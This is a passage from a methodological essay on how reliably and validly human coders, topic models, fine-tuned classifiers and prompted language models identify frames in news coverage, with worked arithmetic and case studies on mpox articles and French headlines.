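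Lacy and colleagues recommend reporting percent agreement alongside alpha, and replacing alpha with AC1 when agreement is high but alpha is low. For a yes-or-no frame, it would be simpler to report how many items both coders marked yes, both marked no, only the first marked yes, and only the second marked yes. Readers could calculate every coefficient from those four counts.

### What counts as enough

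The usual cut-offs also come from Krippendorff's handbook. Researchers can rely on variables with an alpha above 0.800 and should use those between 0.667 and 0.800 only for tentative conclusions. These cut-offs are conventions, and Lacy and colleagues call for research on how different levels of reliability affect a study's conclusions. Krippendorff himself considers 0.80 "a pretty low standard" compared with those in engineering or medicine.

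Other fields are more lenient. In 1977 the biostatisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed verbal labels for kappa that medical and computing papers still use: 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". They admitted that the divisions were arbitrary. The coders' 0.61 on the tent camp would be "substantial" on this scale but too low for even tentative conclusions on Krippendorff's. Some rules are looser still. For their own coding in *Content Analysis in Mass Communication*, Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken (2002) accepted a variable if alpha was at least 0.70 or, failing that, if percent agreement was at least 90, so the bottom row of the table above would pass.

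An alpha from a test sample is also only an estimate. In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five people rated up to 40 newspaper articles on whether a political challenger looked like a sure loser, somewhat competitive, competitive or a likely winner. Alpha was 0.76 when near misses counted as smaller disagreements, and 0.48 when all disagreements counted the same. Hayes and Krippendorff drew 10,000 random resamples from the pairs of ratings and recalculated alpha for each, again counting near misses as smaller disagreements. The middle 95 percent of the results ran from 0.71 to 0.81. Based on the resamples, Hayes and Krippendorff estimated about a 95 percent chance that the true alpha was below 0.80 and about a 1 percent chance that it was below 0.70.

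Estimates of alpha are less precise when a frame is rare. For the coders who reached 0.61 on 100 articles, a standard approximation gives a range of roughly 0.4 to 0.8, which includes both unacceptable and acceptable values on Krippendorff's scale. In the table's third row, where both coders marked the frame present in only five articles, changing one code to settle a disagreement could raise alpha from 0.45 to 0.52.

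### What published studies report

A reader can apply these standards only if a study reports its reliability figures. Matthes (2009), in *What's in a Frame?*, examined 131 framing studies published in 15 journals between 1990 and 2005 and listed insufficient reporting of reliability among the field's main problems.

Two audits of content analysis in general show how often articles leave out information about reliability. Lombard and colleagues found some report of reliability in 69 percent of 200 articles from 1994 to 1998. Of those that reported it, 59 percent gave no figure for any individual variable and 86 percent did not state how much training the coders had needed. In *Assessing the Reporting of Reliability in Published Content Analyses*, Lovejoy, Watson and colleagues (2014) examined 581 articles published in three leading journals between 1985 and 2010 and found no reliability check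 in 24 percent. Of the remaining 441, about half used a coefficient that corrects for chance, 37 percent tested a random sample or all of their material, and 27 percent (about a fifth of all 581 articles) reported reliability coefficients for every variable.

The missing reliability figures for single variables matter most for frames. An average over all variables includes easy ones, such as an article's date or newspaper, so it can be acceptable even when coders disagree badly about the frame. Lovejoy and colleagues found that the reporting of coefficients improved over the period but the sampling did not. *Three Decades of Reliability in Communication Content Analyses*, which extends the audit to 672 articles and through 2014, reports further room for improvement and slight declines in the latest years. So for many older framing studies, nobody can tell how consistently people coded the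 frames, which makes their codes doubtful material for training or testing a model.

### Stability, replicability and accuracy

Even a well-reported coefficient has to come from the right comparison. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, separates three things that researchers call reliability:

- stability: the same coder codes the same articles again and gives the same codes;
- replicability, or intercoder reliability: different coders give the same codes;
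- accuracy: the codes match a standard that researchers have reason to trust.

Accuracy is the strongest evidence of reliability, and stability is the weakest. But testing accuracy requires a trusted standard, which rarely exists, and a standard that covered all the articles would make coding them unnecessary. Content analysts therefore usually test replicability.

Running a model twice on the same text tests its stability. In 2015 Lacy and colleagues wrote that "computers are 100% reliable", meaning that a program following fixed rules always gives the same output. They added that the method therefore had no equivalent of a test of the codebook. A language model may not be stable, because it usually picks its words with some randomness. A researcher can remove most of the variation by having it always choose the most probable word, but this does not make the codes more correct. For example,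 a model that treats every mention of needles as a sign of the safety frame will do so on every run.

When Nakamura and colleagues made small changes to the prompt, most models changed their codes more often on texts that the human coders had disagreed on. A code that changes between runs can therefore be used to flag an article for a person to check, but reruns can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

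### Independent errors and shared ones

Replicability is better evidence than stability because a second coder is unlikely to have all of the first one's quirks. This holds only if the coders work independently. Suppose two people each miscode 10 percent of articles for a yes-or-no frame. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. If their errors are independent, that happens on 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 18 percent of articles. If they make identical errors, it never happens. In general,

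disagreement = 2e(1 − e)(1 − r),

where e is each coder's error rate and r is the correlation between their errors. The table works this out for a frame that half the articles carry, with misses and false alarms equally likely.

| Errors | Disagree | Both wrong | Errors among agreed codes | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (r = 0) | 18% | 1% | 1% | 0.64 |
| Partly shared (r = 0.5) | 9% | 5.5% | 6% | 0.82 |
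| Identical (r = 1) | 0% | 10% | 10% | 1.00 |

The coders are equally accurate in every row. When their errors are independent, their agreement falls below Krippendorff's lower cut-off, even though the codes they agree on are almost always right. Their agreement passes the higher cut-off when their errors are partly shared. Artstein and Poesio compare such coders to two witnesses who agree because they have the same prejudice.

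By the same arithmetic, a perfect model would agree with each of the independent coders on 90 percent of articles, while the two coders would agree with each other on only 82 percent. Nakamura and colleagues found a similar pattern in the seven studies where people agreed least. Average alpha among the people was 0.28, but between models and people it was 0.29 to 0.44 for all but the oldest model. Agreement alone can't show whether the models were less erratic than the people or had picked up the mistakes that people commonly make.

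Conversation is the usual threat to independence among human coders. For a reliability test, Krippendorff requires coders to work only from identical written instructions and not to discuss the task with each other. He warns that choosing close acquaintances as coders, training them without recording what they learned, or letting them settle doubts by consensus will inflate agreement. If two coders decide between themselves that a charity's complaint about litter counts as a danger to outsiders, they will agree with each other from then on, but a third coder who has only the codebook will not agree with them unless somebody writes the decision down.

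Discussion may still improve the codes, so coders need only keep it out of the reliability test. Lacy and colleagues advise practising on articles from outside the study and including at least one coder who did not help write the codebook. For disagreements that remain, they prefer to pick one of the two codes at random. This will sometimes keep the worse code, but it doesn't favour the more forceful coder.

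Nakamura's team tried to improve agreement through the codebook alone. Its three members coded 100 texts for whether they concerned an adversary's domestic politics, without discussing them, and reached an alpha of about 0.27. The team then wrote clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, and when the same three people coded the same texts again, alpha rose to 0.64. Part of the gain could come from their having already seen the texts and written the new rules. But several language models, which had only the written rules, reached between 0.54 and 0.64 with the human coders under the new codebook, so much of the improvement probably came from the rules themselves. Two of the smaller models did worse with the longer instructions.

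### Do language models make the same mistakes?

A researcher can easily replace the second coder with a second model, or let several models vote. If three models each miscode 10 percent of articles independently, at least two of them will be wrong on only 2.8 percent, so the majority code will be much more accurate than any single model's. If the models make identical errors, voting does not improve accuracy. *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* (2026) cautions that agreement between models from different companies does not show that they are independent.

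*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest measurement of how often models make the same mistakes. It compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. When two models in the first set were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In the second set, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If this trend has continued, newer models make fewer mistakes but share more of those that remain.

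These percentages do not carry over directly to a yes-or-no frame. With only two possible codes, two models that are both wrong about an article always give the same code, so the relevant measure is how often they are wrong about the same articles. In another test, which is closer to coding, Kim and colleagues had twenty models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, then subtracted human ratings from the models' ratings to get each model's errors. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of that correlation may come from the human ratings, because an odd human rating makes every model appear to err in the same direction. The same problem arises whenever researchers score several models against one set of reference labels.

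Other recent measurements point the same way:

- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of three models from different companies on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. The comparable figure for human forecasters is usually 0.1 to 0.3, though it comes from other research on other questions, and an event that surprises everybody will push all forecasts off in the same direction.
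- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent, although at least one model knew the answer to 98.4 percent. Fifteen models with independent errors would have reached more than 99 percent by voting even if each were right only 80 percent of the time.

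*Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) provides a counterexample from a task more like content analysis. Seven models and two people coded descriptions of rituals for six features of synchrony, or how far participants act in time with one another. For all six features, the models agreed with each other less than the people did. The paper concludes that voting among the models would therefore help little. That would be true if most models were often wrong, but disagreement alone is not an argument against voting, which works best when models make different mistakes.

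None of these studies coded news frames, and the correlations vary too much between tasks to assume a figure for framing. A researcher can measure the correlation on articles that people have already coded, by checking whether two models err on the same articles more often than expected from their error rates. Two models that each err on 10 percent of articles would both be wrong on about 1 percent if their errors were independent. If both are wrong on 6 percent, the second model adds little.

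Nakamura and colleagues suggest using disagreement among models to find ambiguous texts. In their more reliable studies, the 13 models disagreed over texts that divided the human coders about as much as if two models had dissented on each text. Where the human coders were unanimous, the models disagreed less than if one had dissented on each text. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence that the coding is correct. The first headline about the tent camp left readers to assume that its residents lit the fires. If the codebook counts only explicit statements of cause, but every person and model makes that assumption, they will all wrongly record the camp as the cause of the fires, and alpha for such headlines will not reveal the mistake.

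## What evidence shows that the codes capture the frame and not something else?

Comparing coders with one another cannot reveal a mistake they all share, so a researcher has to compare their codes with something else. Methodologists used to treat the possible comparisons as separate types of validity. According to Birkenmaier, Lechner and Wagner (2023), in *ValiTex*, most now treat them as different kinds of evidence about whether the measure reflects the construct. They add that the use of text models is not based on a theory of language. Researchers use a model because it worked on similar problems or because no other method can handle so much text. They therefore need new evidence whenever they apply it to new material.

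### Kinds of validity evidence

A codebook has content validity if it covers the whole construct. A codebook for the public safety frame that listed fires and needles but not assaults would miss part of it, and a whole set of frames can have gaps too. A small "Other" category is weak evidence that a set of frames covers the material. In *Generalizability of Media Frames*, by Daffara, Dattawad and colleagues (2025), two students, one Brazilian and one Portuguese, applied the 15 categories of the Media Frames Corpus to 300 Brazilian news articles. They put about 13 percent of the articles under "Other", much the same share as in the American corpus, but they often used broad categories such as Economic when nothing more specific fitted, and they never used Cultural Identity. *Framing in the Presence of Supporting Data* (2024) finds the same categories too broad for news about the economy, where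 "economic" describes the subject but not how an article presents it.

Criterion validity is agreement with a measure that researchers have more reason to trust. *Capturing a News Frame* (Eisele, Heidenreich and colleagues, 2023) studied how Austrian newspapers covered the European Union and checked its six coders against the instructors who had trained them. The coders agreed with the instructors 72 percent of the time when identifying the passages that contained a frame.

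Convergent validity means that the codes go along with other measures of the same frame. Discriminant validity means that they can be told apart from measures of other things, such as topic or tone. Headline B about the tent camp is at least as negative as headline A but has no safety frame, so a safety measure that scored both headlines high would be picking up tone. Suppose a model's safety scores have a correlation of 0.50 with readers' ratings of how dangerous the camp sounds, which seems decent. If the scores and the ratings each have a correlation of 0.70 with negative tone, the correlation that remains after adjusting for tone is

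(0.50 − 0.70 × 0.70) ÷ (1 − 0.70²) = 0.02.

Nearly all of the apparent convergence then comes from tone, which is especially easy to code in place of the frame when a study is about how a person is portrayed.

A known-groups test checks whether outlets differ in the ways theory predicts. Semetko and Valkenburg found more responsibility and conflict framing in serious Dutch outlets and more human interest framing in sensationalist ones, as most people would expect. A failed test can reveal a badly defined category. Daffara and colleagues describe work on migration by Julia Mendelsohn and colleagues, in which the generic cultural identity frame was only slightly more common in liberal texts. Mendelsohn's team then added two narrower frames, immigrants as a source of cultural diversity and immigrants as a threat to national cohesion. The diversity frame was clearly more common in liberal texts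 and the threat frame in conservative ones, a large difference that the generic frame had hidden.

### Visible words and interpretation

In 1999 James Potter and Deborah Levine-Donnerstein divided what coders record into manifest content, which is on the surface of a text, and two kinds of latent content, pattern and projective. Coders identify pattern content by recognising a combination of visible cues. For projective content, they have to rely more on their own understanding of the world. In headline A, the word "needles" is manifest content. The words "fires", "needles" and "alarm" together form a pattern that presents the camp as a danger to its neighbours. A judgement about whether the headline is unfair to the residents is projective.

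Coders agree most easily on rules about manifest content, but frames are mostly latent, so reliable codes can still miss the frame. *Taming our wild data* (van Enschot, Spooren and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with sarcasm. Researchers who search for phrases such as "yeah right" get codes that anyone could reproduce, but they miss sarcasm that doesn't use those phrases. The codes can also be wrong when such a phrase is present. For example, "Gerald Ford was a great president. Yeah right" is more likely to be sarcastic if a Democrat wrote it than if a Republican did.

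Koenig defends keywords as indicators, arguing that parts of a latent frame usually appear explicitly in the text. He still considers them ill-suited to the conflict frame, which depends more on a text's structure than on its vocabulary. Even a good keyword can mislead. The German word "Freiheit" (freedom) may indicate a liberal frame, but it also occurs in the name of a newspaper, *Junge Freiheit*.

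Researchers can also raise agreement by choosing easier material. Van Enschot's team cites research by Van den Bergh and colleagues on children's spelling, in which coders agreed on every mistake in dictations. But the number of mistakes a child made in dictation hardly predicted the number in the child's own writing, with correlations between .11 and .17. Researchers who drop every news article their coders disagreed about take a similar risk, because they probably lose the subtler examples of the frame.

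A rule about patterns is often a reasonable compromise. For example, "Code 1 if the text mentions harm to outsiders and traces it to the camp" requires some interpretation but specifies which interpretation coders should make. This rule will usually produce lower agreement than a search for the word "needles", but it may measure the frame better.

### When frame and topic coincide

A fine-tuned classifier learns whatever features of the text predict the labels, without being given the definition of a frame. If frame and topic coincide in the labelled articles, it can score well by recognising the topic.

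Suppose people have coded 200 articles about the tent camp, of which 100 are about fires and 100 are about shelters. The safety frame is present in 90 of the fire articles and 10 of the shelter articles. A model that codes every fire article 1 and every shelter article 0 has a precision, recall and F1 of 0.90. In another city, newspapers might use the frame in 30 of 100 fire articles and 30 of 100 shelter articles. The same model would have a precision of 0.30, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.38 there. The researcher could have noticed in the first city that the model was coding the topic instead of the frame by calculating kappa separately for each topic. Kappa is 0 among the fire articles because the model gives them all the same code.

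Something like this probably happened to Kwak, An and Ahn (2020) in *A Systematic Media Frame Analysis of 1.5 Million New York Times Articles*. They fine-tuned BERT on articles from the Media Frames Corpus about immigration, smoking and same-sex marriage. The model reached an F1 of 0.71 on other articles from the corpus, and they then applied it to 18 years of the newspaper's articles on all subjects. It assigned the Cultural identity frame to half of the articles in the Sports section. That frame is supposed to cover a social group's traditions, customs or values in relation to a policy issue, which few match reports discuss. The words most typical of the Public opinion frame included "protesters" and "poll" but also "derby", "scored" and "yards".

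Kwak and colleagues take the match between frames and newspaper sections as a sign that their classifier works. For example, the Economic frame was the most common in Business, at 68 percent of articles. But a classifier that recognised only topics, not frames, would produce the same match. They also found that the Cultural identity frame became more common over the years, and suggested that society's cultural needs had grown more sophisticated. The increase could equally mean that sport and the arts took up a larger share of the newspaper.

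A classifier can also learn to recognise the outlet. If it coded every article in a tabloid's house style as human interest, it would easily pass a known-groups test that checks whether tabloids use that frame more often than other outlets.

### Do topic models find frames?

A topic model needs no labelled articles. In the usual version, latent Dirichlet allocation or LDA, each topic is a set of word probabilities and each article is a mixture of topics. The probability that a word drawn from article d is the word w is

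P(w | d) = Σₖ P(k | d) × P(w | k),

where the sum runs over all topics k. The software estimates both sets of probabilities from the words that tend to occur in the same articles, ignoring their order. The researcher reads each topic's most probable words and gives it a name. Many studies then treat the topics as frames.

Defenders of using topic models to identify frames usually add a step or set conditions before treating topics as frames. Walter and Ophir, in *News Frame Analysis* (2019), treat topics as elements of frames and group them into "packages" with an algorithm that detects communities in networks. *Topic modeling for frame analysis* (2022), a study of climate coverage in India and the United States, accepts topics as a proxy for frames only if the researcher defines frames as connections between concepts, uses texts about a single theme, and validates the topics as frames. Topic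 modeling can also find frames that researchers didn't list beforehand, which a fixed codebook cannot do.

Critics such as Nicholls and Culpepper (2020), in *Computational identification of media frames*, doubt that groups of words can capture anything as complex as a frame. Eisele's team adds that a topic model responds to any difference in word co-occurrence, so its output mixes frames with issues. In an example from COVID-19 coverage, *OpenFraming* (2020) notes that a topic about economic consequences corresponds to a known generic frame, but that whether a topic about the sports industry is a frame at all is debatable. *Framing and Agenda-setting in Russian News* (2018) compared a topic model with lists of words for each generic frame. The topics were more concrete and more specific to the collection, and none captured the Quality of Life frame.

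Eisele and colleagues tested three methods against human codes for 4,800 articles, drawn from 547,617 about the European Union. The first was an LDA model with 100 topics, which two people assigned to the frames in the codebook. The second was a topic model that started from keywords for each frame. The third was a set of supervised classifiers trained on the human codes.

| Frame | LDA precision | LDA recall | LDA F1 | Keyword model F1 | Supervised F1 |
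|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.86 |
| Political | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.83 |
| Law and order | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| External regulation | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| Policy prescription | 0.39 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.82 |

The LDA model had passed the usual checks before it did so badly here. In one check, people saw five words from a topic and one intruder, and they picked out the intruder 85 percent of the time. This shows that a topic's words belong together, but they would also belong together if the topic captured only a subject and not a frame. The team also noted that economic topics increased after the financial crisis and refugee topics peaked after 2015, but any measure of subject matter would have shown the same changes.

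The comparison is somewhat unfair to topic models. Eleven years of news about the European Union covers far more than a single theme, so the corpus fails one of the three conditions above. Eisele's team also reduced the topic models' output to the most prevalent frame in each article, which lowers recall when coders have recorded several frames. The supervised classifiers also seem to have had an advantage, because the team gave them passages that coders had already picked out as input.

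A narrower collection would leave less room for confusion. If every article is about the tent camp, a topic made up of "fire", "needles" and "police" is a plausible sign of the safety frame. But an article that dismisses the neighbours' fears would use those words too, and a model that ignores word order is unlikely to distinguish the two. *OpenFraming* proposes using topics to suggest frames for a codebook and having people and supervised classifiers do the coding, which seems the most defensible approach.

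### Tests that expose a substitute cue

Researchers usually test a classifier on a random part of the labelled articles. Every issue and every newspaper then occurs in both the training and the test articles, so a cue tied to a particular issue or newspaper works as well in the test as in training. A harder test uses issues that the classifier has never seen. Khanehzar and colleagues applied the Media Frames Corpus categories to Australian parliamentary speeches and found that accuracy fell. Daffara's team used their Brazilian articles to test prompted language models and two classifiers that they had fine-tuned on the American corpus.

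| Model | Accuracy, American | Accuracy, Brazilian | F1, American | F1, Brazilian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Multilingual-E5, fine-tuned | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

GPT-4o's gain in accuracy is partly an effect of the scoring. On the Brazilian articles, a code counted as correct if it matched either of two students' codes, which is more lenient than using a single reference label. The team also calculated F1 for each student and averaged the results, and on that measure GPT-4o was level with the better classifier. The fine-tuned models' large lead on the American articles did not recur on the Brazilian ones, so it must have depended on something particular to the American corpus. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model might well do better on both sets of articles.

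The issues, the country, the language and the coders all changed at once, so the drop doesn't prove that the classifiers had relied on topics. Daffara and colleagues also point out that the fall in Khanehzar's study could come from a change in how common each frame was. Recall for each frame helps separate these explanations. If only the frames' shares change, a classifier should still find the same proportion of the articles that carry each frame, although its precision may fall. If recall falls as well, the texts themselves must differ in a way that affects the classifier.

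A researcher can train a classifier on all newspapers but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each newspaper. A large drop in performance on the newspapers left out suggests that the classifier learned the house style of particular papers.

Pairs of texts are a more direct test. The researcher finds or writes pairs on the same topic in which only one text carries the frame, like headlines A and B. A model that relies on topic will give both texts the same code, so it will get half of the texts right but never a whole pair, whereas tossing a coin for each text would get a quarter of the pairs right on average. The researcher should therefore count how many pairs are coded entirely correctly instead of how many texts are. Pairs with the same frame but different topics, such as articles about a dangerous camp and a dangerous nightclub, test whether the code stays the same when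 it should. Pairs written for the test allow the most control but may be more clear-cut than real news.

### F1 and the reference labels

A high F1 is criterion evidence that a model reproduces the reference labels on articles like those in the test, and it can't be better evidence than the labels themselves. Suppose a frame is present in 20 of 100 articles, and the human labels are wrong for 10 percent of the articles with the frame and 10 percent of those without it. The labels then mark 26 articles, 18 of them correctly. Scored against these labels, a model that classified every article correctly would have a precision of 0.90, a recall of 0.69 and an F1 of 0.78, while a model that reproduced every label, including the mistakes, would have an F1 of 1.

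The labels in Eisele's study may reflect more than the frames themselves. In a test before the main coding, alpha among the six coders was 0.17 for which passages contained a frame and 0.57 for whether an article contained any frame. Agreement was satisfactory once the instructors had picked out the passages. Some coders also seemed to use the Political, Economic and Policy prescription frames as default categories. Supervised classifiers reached an F1 above 0.80 for all three, but a classifier could also score well by reproducing the coders' default choices.

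Vague definitions can also limit a model that was never trained on the labels. Daffara and colleagues found that, on the American corpus, GPT-4o did worst on the frames that the human coders had agreed on least. They attribute this to the definitions, which would have caused trouble for both the coders and the model.

### What researchers do in practice

Studies that use automated text analysis seldom report the full range of evidence. Baden, Pipal and colleagues (2022), in *Three Gaps in Computational Text Analysis Methods for Social Sciences*, concluded from a broad review that developers had put technology before validity. In another review, Birkenmaier and colleagues found that researchers had named the type of evidence provided by only 9 percent of the validation steps in published papers. Low (2026), in *Text Psychometrics*, similarly complains that researchers generally don't hold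 language models that measure psychological constructs to the standards they apply to questionnaires.

The most detailed figures are for topic models. *Beyond standardization* (Bernhard-Harrer, Ashour and colleagues, 2025) examined 789 studies published between 2004 and 2022. Among those with a substantive research question, 77 percent inspected the topics for plausibility, 32 percent compared them with outside information such as real events, and 23 percent calculated error rates against a standard such as human codes. The review included only papers that mentioned validity in connection with their topic model, so the shares among all topic-model studies are probably lower. It also found no sign that researchers were converging on a standard set of checks.

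Inspection can be undemanding. *Framing the News* (2023) describes a study that kept a topic as a frame if its description fitted at least eight of the topic's top ten articles. Those are the articles in which the topic is strongest, so the check can't show how many weaker cases the model got wrong or how many it missed. Hase (2021) observes that many automated framing studies lack a clear definition of a frame, which leaves nothing definite to validate against.

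Bernhard-Harrer and colleagues argue that topic models may never have a standard test. Different models of the same texts can be useful for different purposes, so researchers should judge each model by how well it serves its purpose. That standard is reasonable for using topics to explore a collection of articles, but not for reporting them as frames. A study that reports topics as frames makes a claim about how newspapers present an issue, and the claim is false if the topics only record which issues the newspapers cover.

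## How closely do automated methods match trained coders?

In most published tests, automated coders agree with trained coders less than trained coders agree with one another after discussing difficult cases. The best models sometimes do as well as people who have only read the codebook. These comparisons depend heavily on how each study chose its reference labels, and few studies score people and models the same way.

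The first tests of chatbots, several of which Kunjar and colleagues list, are now mainly of historical interest. In one, GPT-3.5 picked the right generic frame for 43 percent of television transcripts. In another, on headlines about gun violence, the best F1 scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were between 0.6 and 0.7, and smaller fine-tuned models often did better. Researchers also tended to test the models on public collections such as the Media Frames Corpus, which may have been in the models' training data. Kunjar and colleagues avoided that problem by labelling new material.

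### Seven frames in mpox coverage

The team collected 3,314 articles about the 2022 mpox epidemic from 131 news outlets. Two members read 100 relevant articles and wrote a codebook with seven frames, each described by Entman's four elements. They coded 100 articles for whether each frame appeared at least once, discussed their disagreements and coded again. The first author's codes from the second round became the reference labels.

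Three classifiers, Naïve Bayes, BERT and DeBERTa (a later refinement of BERT), learned from another 400 articles that the first author had labelled. Three language models, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Claude Sonnet 4, received the codebook in a prompt. The table gives Cohen's kappa for agreement between the two people, and for the agreement of the best classifier and the two best language models with the reference labels.

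| Frame | Share of articles | People, round 1 | People, round 2 | DeBERTa | GPT-OSS | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual stigma and transmission | 38% | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Preparedness and surveillance | 31% | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Broader health issues | 21% | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Public health failure | 19% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
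| Racial disparities and the disease's name | 12% | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Global relations | 10% | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| Human interest | 9% | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Average | 20% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.63 |

Claude had the highest average of the models, but DeBERTa did better on the two most common frames, for which it had the most training examples. DeBERTa may also have learned the habits of the first author, who labelled both its training articles and the test articles.

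The scores for rare frames depend on very few articles. Claude scored 0.95 on racial disparities, differing from the first author on one article in 100. It scored 0.88 on human interest, with one miss and one false alarm, and two more errors would have lowered that score to about 0.76.

Some of the low scores may be due to the frames themselves. The preparedness frame covers both calls for aggressive public health measures and resistance to them, and the global relations frame covers both international cooperation and putting one's own country first. By Entman's definition, a frame promotes a particular remedy, so these two look more like subjects of debate. The human coders also agreed least on these two frames after their discussion. A model may therefore do badly on them because they are categories that few coders would find natural.

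Ranking the methods by percent agreement would be misleading here. GPT-OSS agreed with the reference labels 80 percent of the time, no more often than a coder who never recorded any frame would have. Naïve Bayes reached 83 percent, but its kappa was only 0.28. GPT-OSS and Llama recorded frames far too often and had lower precision than BERT and DeBERTa. Kunjar and colleagues suggest that the models may tend to answer "yes", or may not have followed the long codebook, which included rules for when not to use each frame.

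### Why 0.84 and 0.63 are not comparable

The second-round figure of 0.84 compares two coders who had discussed their disagreements, while Claude's 0.63 compares one of those coders with a model that had only the written codebook. If the coders settled a doubtful case without writing down the rule, the second coder could follow their decision but Claude could not. Because the coders had talked, the second round is not a reliability test by Krippendorff's rules.

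The first-round figure of 0.57 is closer to Claude's situation, but that comparison probably favours Claude. In the first round, each coder was compared with another who was still making avoidable mistakes. If the discussion removed some of those mistakes, Claude was compared with more accurate labels. A fair comparison would need a third coder who received the codebook, took no part in the discussion and was scored against the same reference labels.

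The team's simpler task, deciding whether an article was really about mpox, shows how much a second round of coding can raise agreement by itself. The two coders coded 500 articles, disagreed on 41 and reached a kappa of 0.82. They then independently recoded only those 41, so agreement could not fall, and kappa rose to 0.97. If they had tossed coins for the 41, kappa would still have risen to about 0.91. They clearly did better than that, but much of the improvement came from recoding only the disagreements.

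### Relevance and codebook writing

The models ranked in almost the reverse order on relevance. DeBERTa reached a kappa of 0.95, BERT 0.91, Naïve Bayes 0.90 and Claude 0.88, with GPT-OSS last at 0.80. Counting words works well for this task, since an article that mentions monkeypox five times is much more likely to be about the disease than one that mentions it once. Small differences between the scores mean little, because the prompted models coded all 500 articles while the trained classifiers were tested on the 150 or 200 left over from training. Still, a researcher with a few hundred labelled articles would have little reason to pay for a large model for this task.

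Writing the codebook was the most open-ended task. A topic model produced groups of keywords that overlapped with four of the seven human frames. A language model, working in steps from 100 articles, wrote a codebook of 11 frames, and five of the human frames had recognisable counterparts in it. But frames with similar names could cover different concepts. The model's "Global health cooperation" was about obstacles to healthcare around the world, whereas the human "Global relations" also included arguments for putting national interests first. When the team had one model code articles with both codebooks, the codes differed even for frames that seemed similar. Five out of seven isn't an accuracy score, because there is no single correct set of frames, but a study would count different things depending on which codebook it used.

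### Wording in French headlines

A second test used people who had no part in the project. Sobhy (2026), in *Framing by Wording, Framing by Selection*, studied headlines from 25 French news outlets and looked for four devices:

- loaded vocabulary: charged words that a neutral paraphrase could replace;
- blame attribution: wording that makes someone responsible for a bad outcome;
- threat framing: wording that presents a person or event as a danger;
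- rhetorical questions.

"Les migrants envahissent" (migrants are invading) conveys a threat that "Des migrants arrivent" (migrants are arriving) does not. A fifth device, a contrast between "us" and "them", was too unreliable for the main results. These devices are narrower than frames in Entman's sense, but each can help build one.

Three language models from different companies, GPT-OSS-120B, Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.3 70B, labelled 10,000 headlines, and a majority vote decided each code. Two annotators then recoded 499 of them without seeing the models' labels. The last column of the table is calculated from Sobhy's precision and recall. Recall divided by precision gives the ratio of the models' positive codes to the human coders' positive codes, because the number of correct positives equals both the models' total times precision and the human total times recall.

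| Device | Kappa, person with person | Kappa, model with person | Kappa, model majority with agreed human codes | Precision | Recall | Models' count ÷ human count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded vocabulary | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 1.5 |
| Blame attribution | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 1.4 |
| Threat framing | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.86 | 2.0 |
| Rhetorical question | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 1.1 |
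| Us versus them | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 1.8 |

Sobhy calculated the third kappa column after dropping every headline on which the two annotators disagreed, which removed between 11 and 116 of the 499. The remaining headlines are the easier ones, and the annotators agree on all of them by construction. The column's figures are higher than the kappas between the annotators on every device except rhetorical questions, but this doesn't establish that the models agreed with people better than the annotators agreed with each other.

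Suppose two people disagree on 20 headlines in 100, and a model gives the agreed code on 68 of the other 80. Its agreement on those is 85 percent, which looks better than the people's 80 percent. On each of the 20 disputed headlines, however, the model must agree with one person and disagree with the other, so it agrees with each of them on ten, on average. Its agreement with a person over all 100 headlines is then 78 percent. In general, for a yes-or-no code,

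model–person agreement = (1 − d) × a + d ÷ 2,

where d is the share of headlines on which the people disagree and a is the model's agreement with them on the rest.

The first two kappa columns include all the headlines and always compare one coder with one other coder, so they are comparable. In these columns, the models scored 0.07 to 0.13 lower than the people on every device. The third column also benefits from combining three models into a majority vote, which is a legitimate way to use models, but a fair test would compare the majority with each person on all 499 headlines.

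### Twice as many threats

The models' main fault was recording too many devices. They recovered 86 percent of the threats that both people had recorded, but 58 percent of the threats they recorded were ones neither person had recorded. A researcher who counted the models' codes on these headlines would report about twice as much threat framing as the two annotators found. On whether a headline contained any device at all, kappa with the agreed human codes was only 0.46, even after Sobhy had dropped the disputed cases. A single false alarm on any device is enough to miscode a headline that has none.

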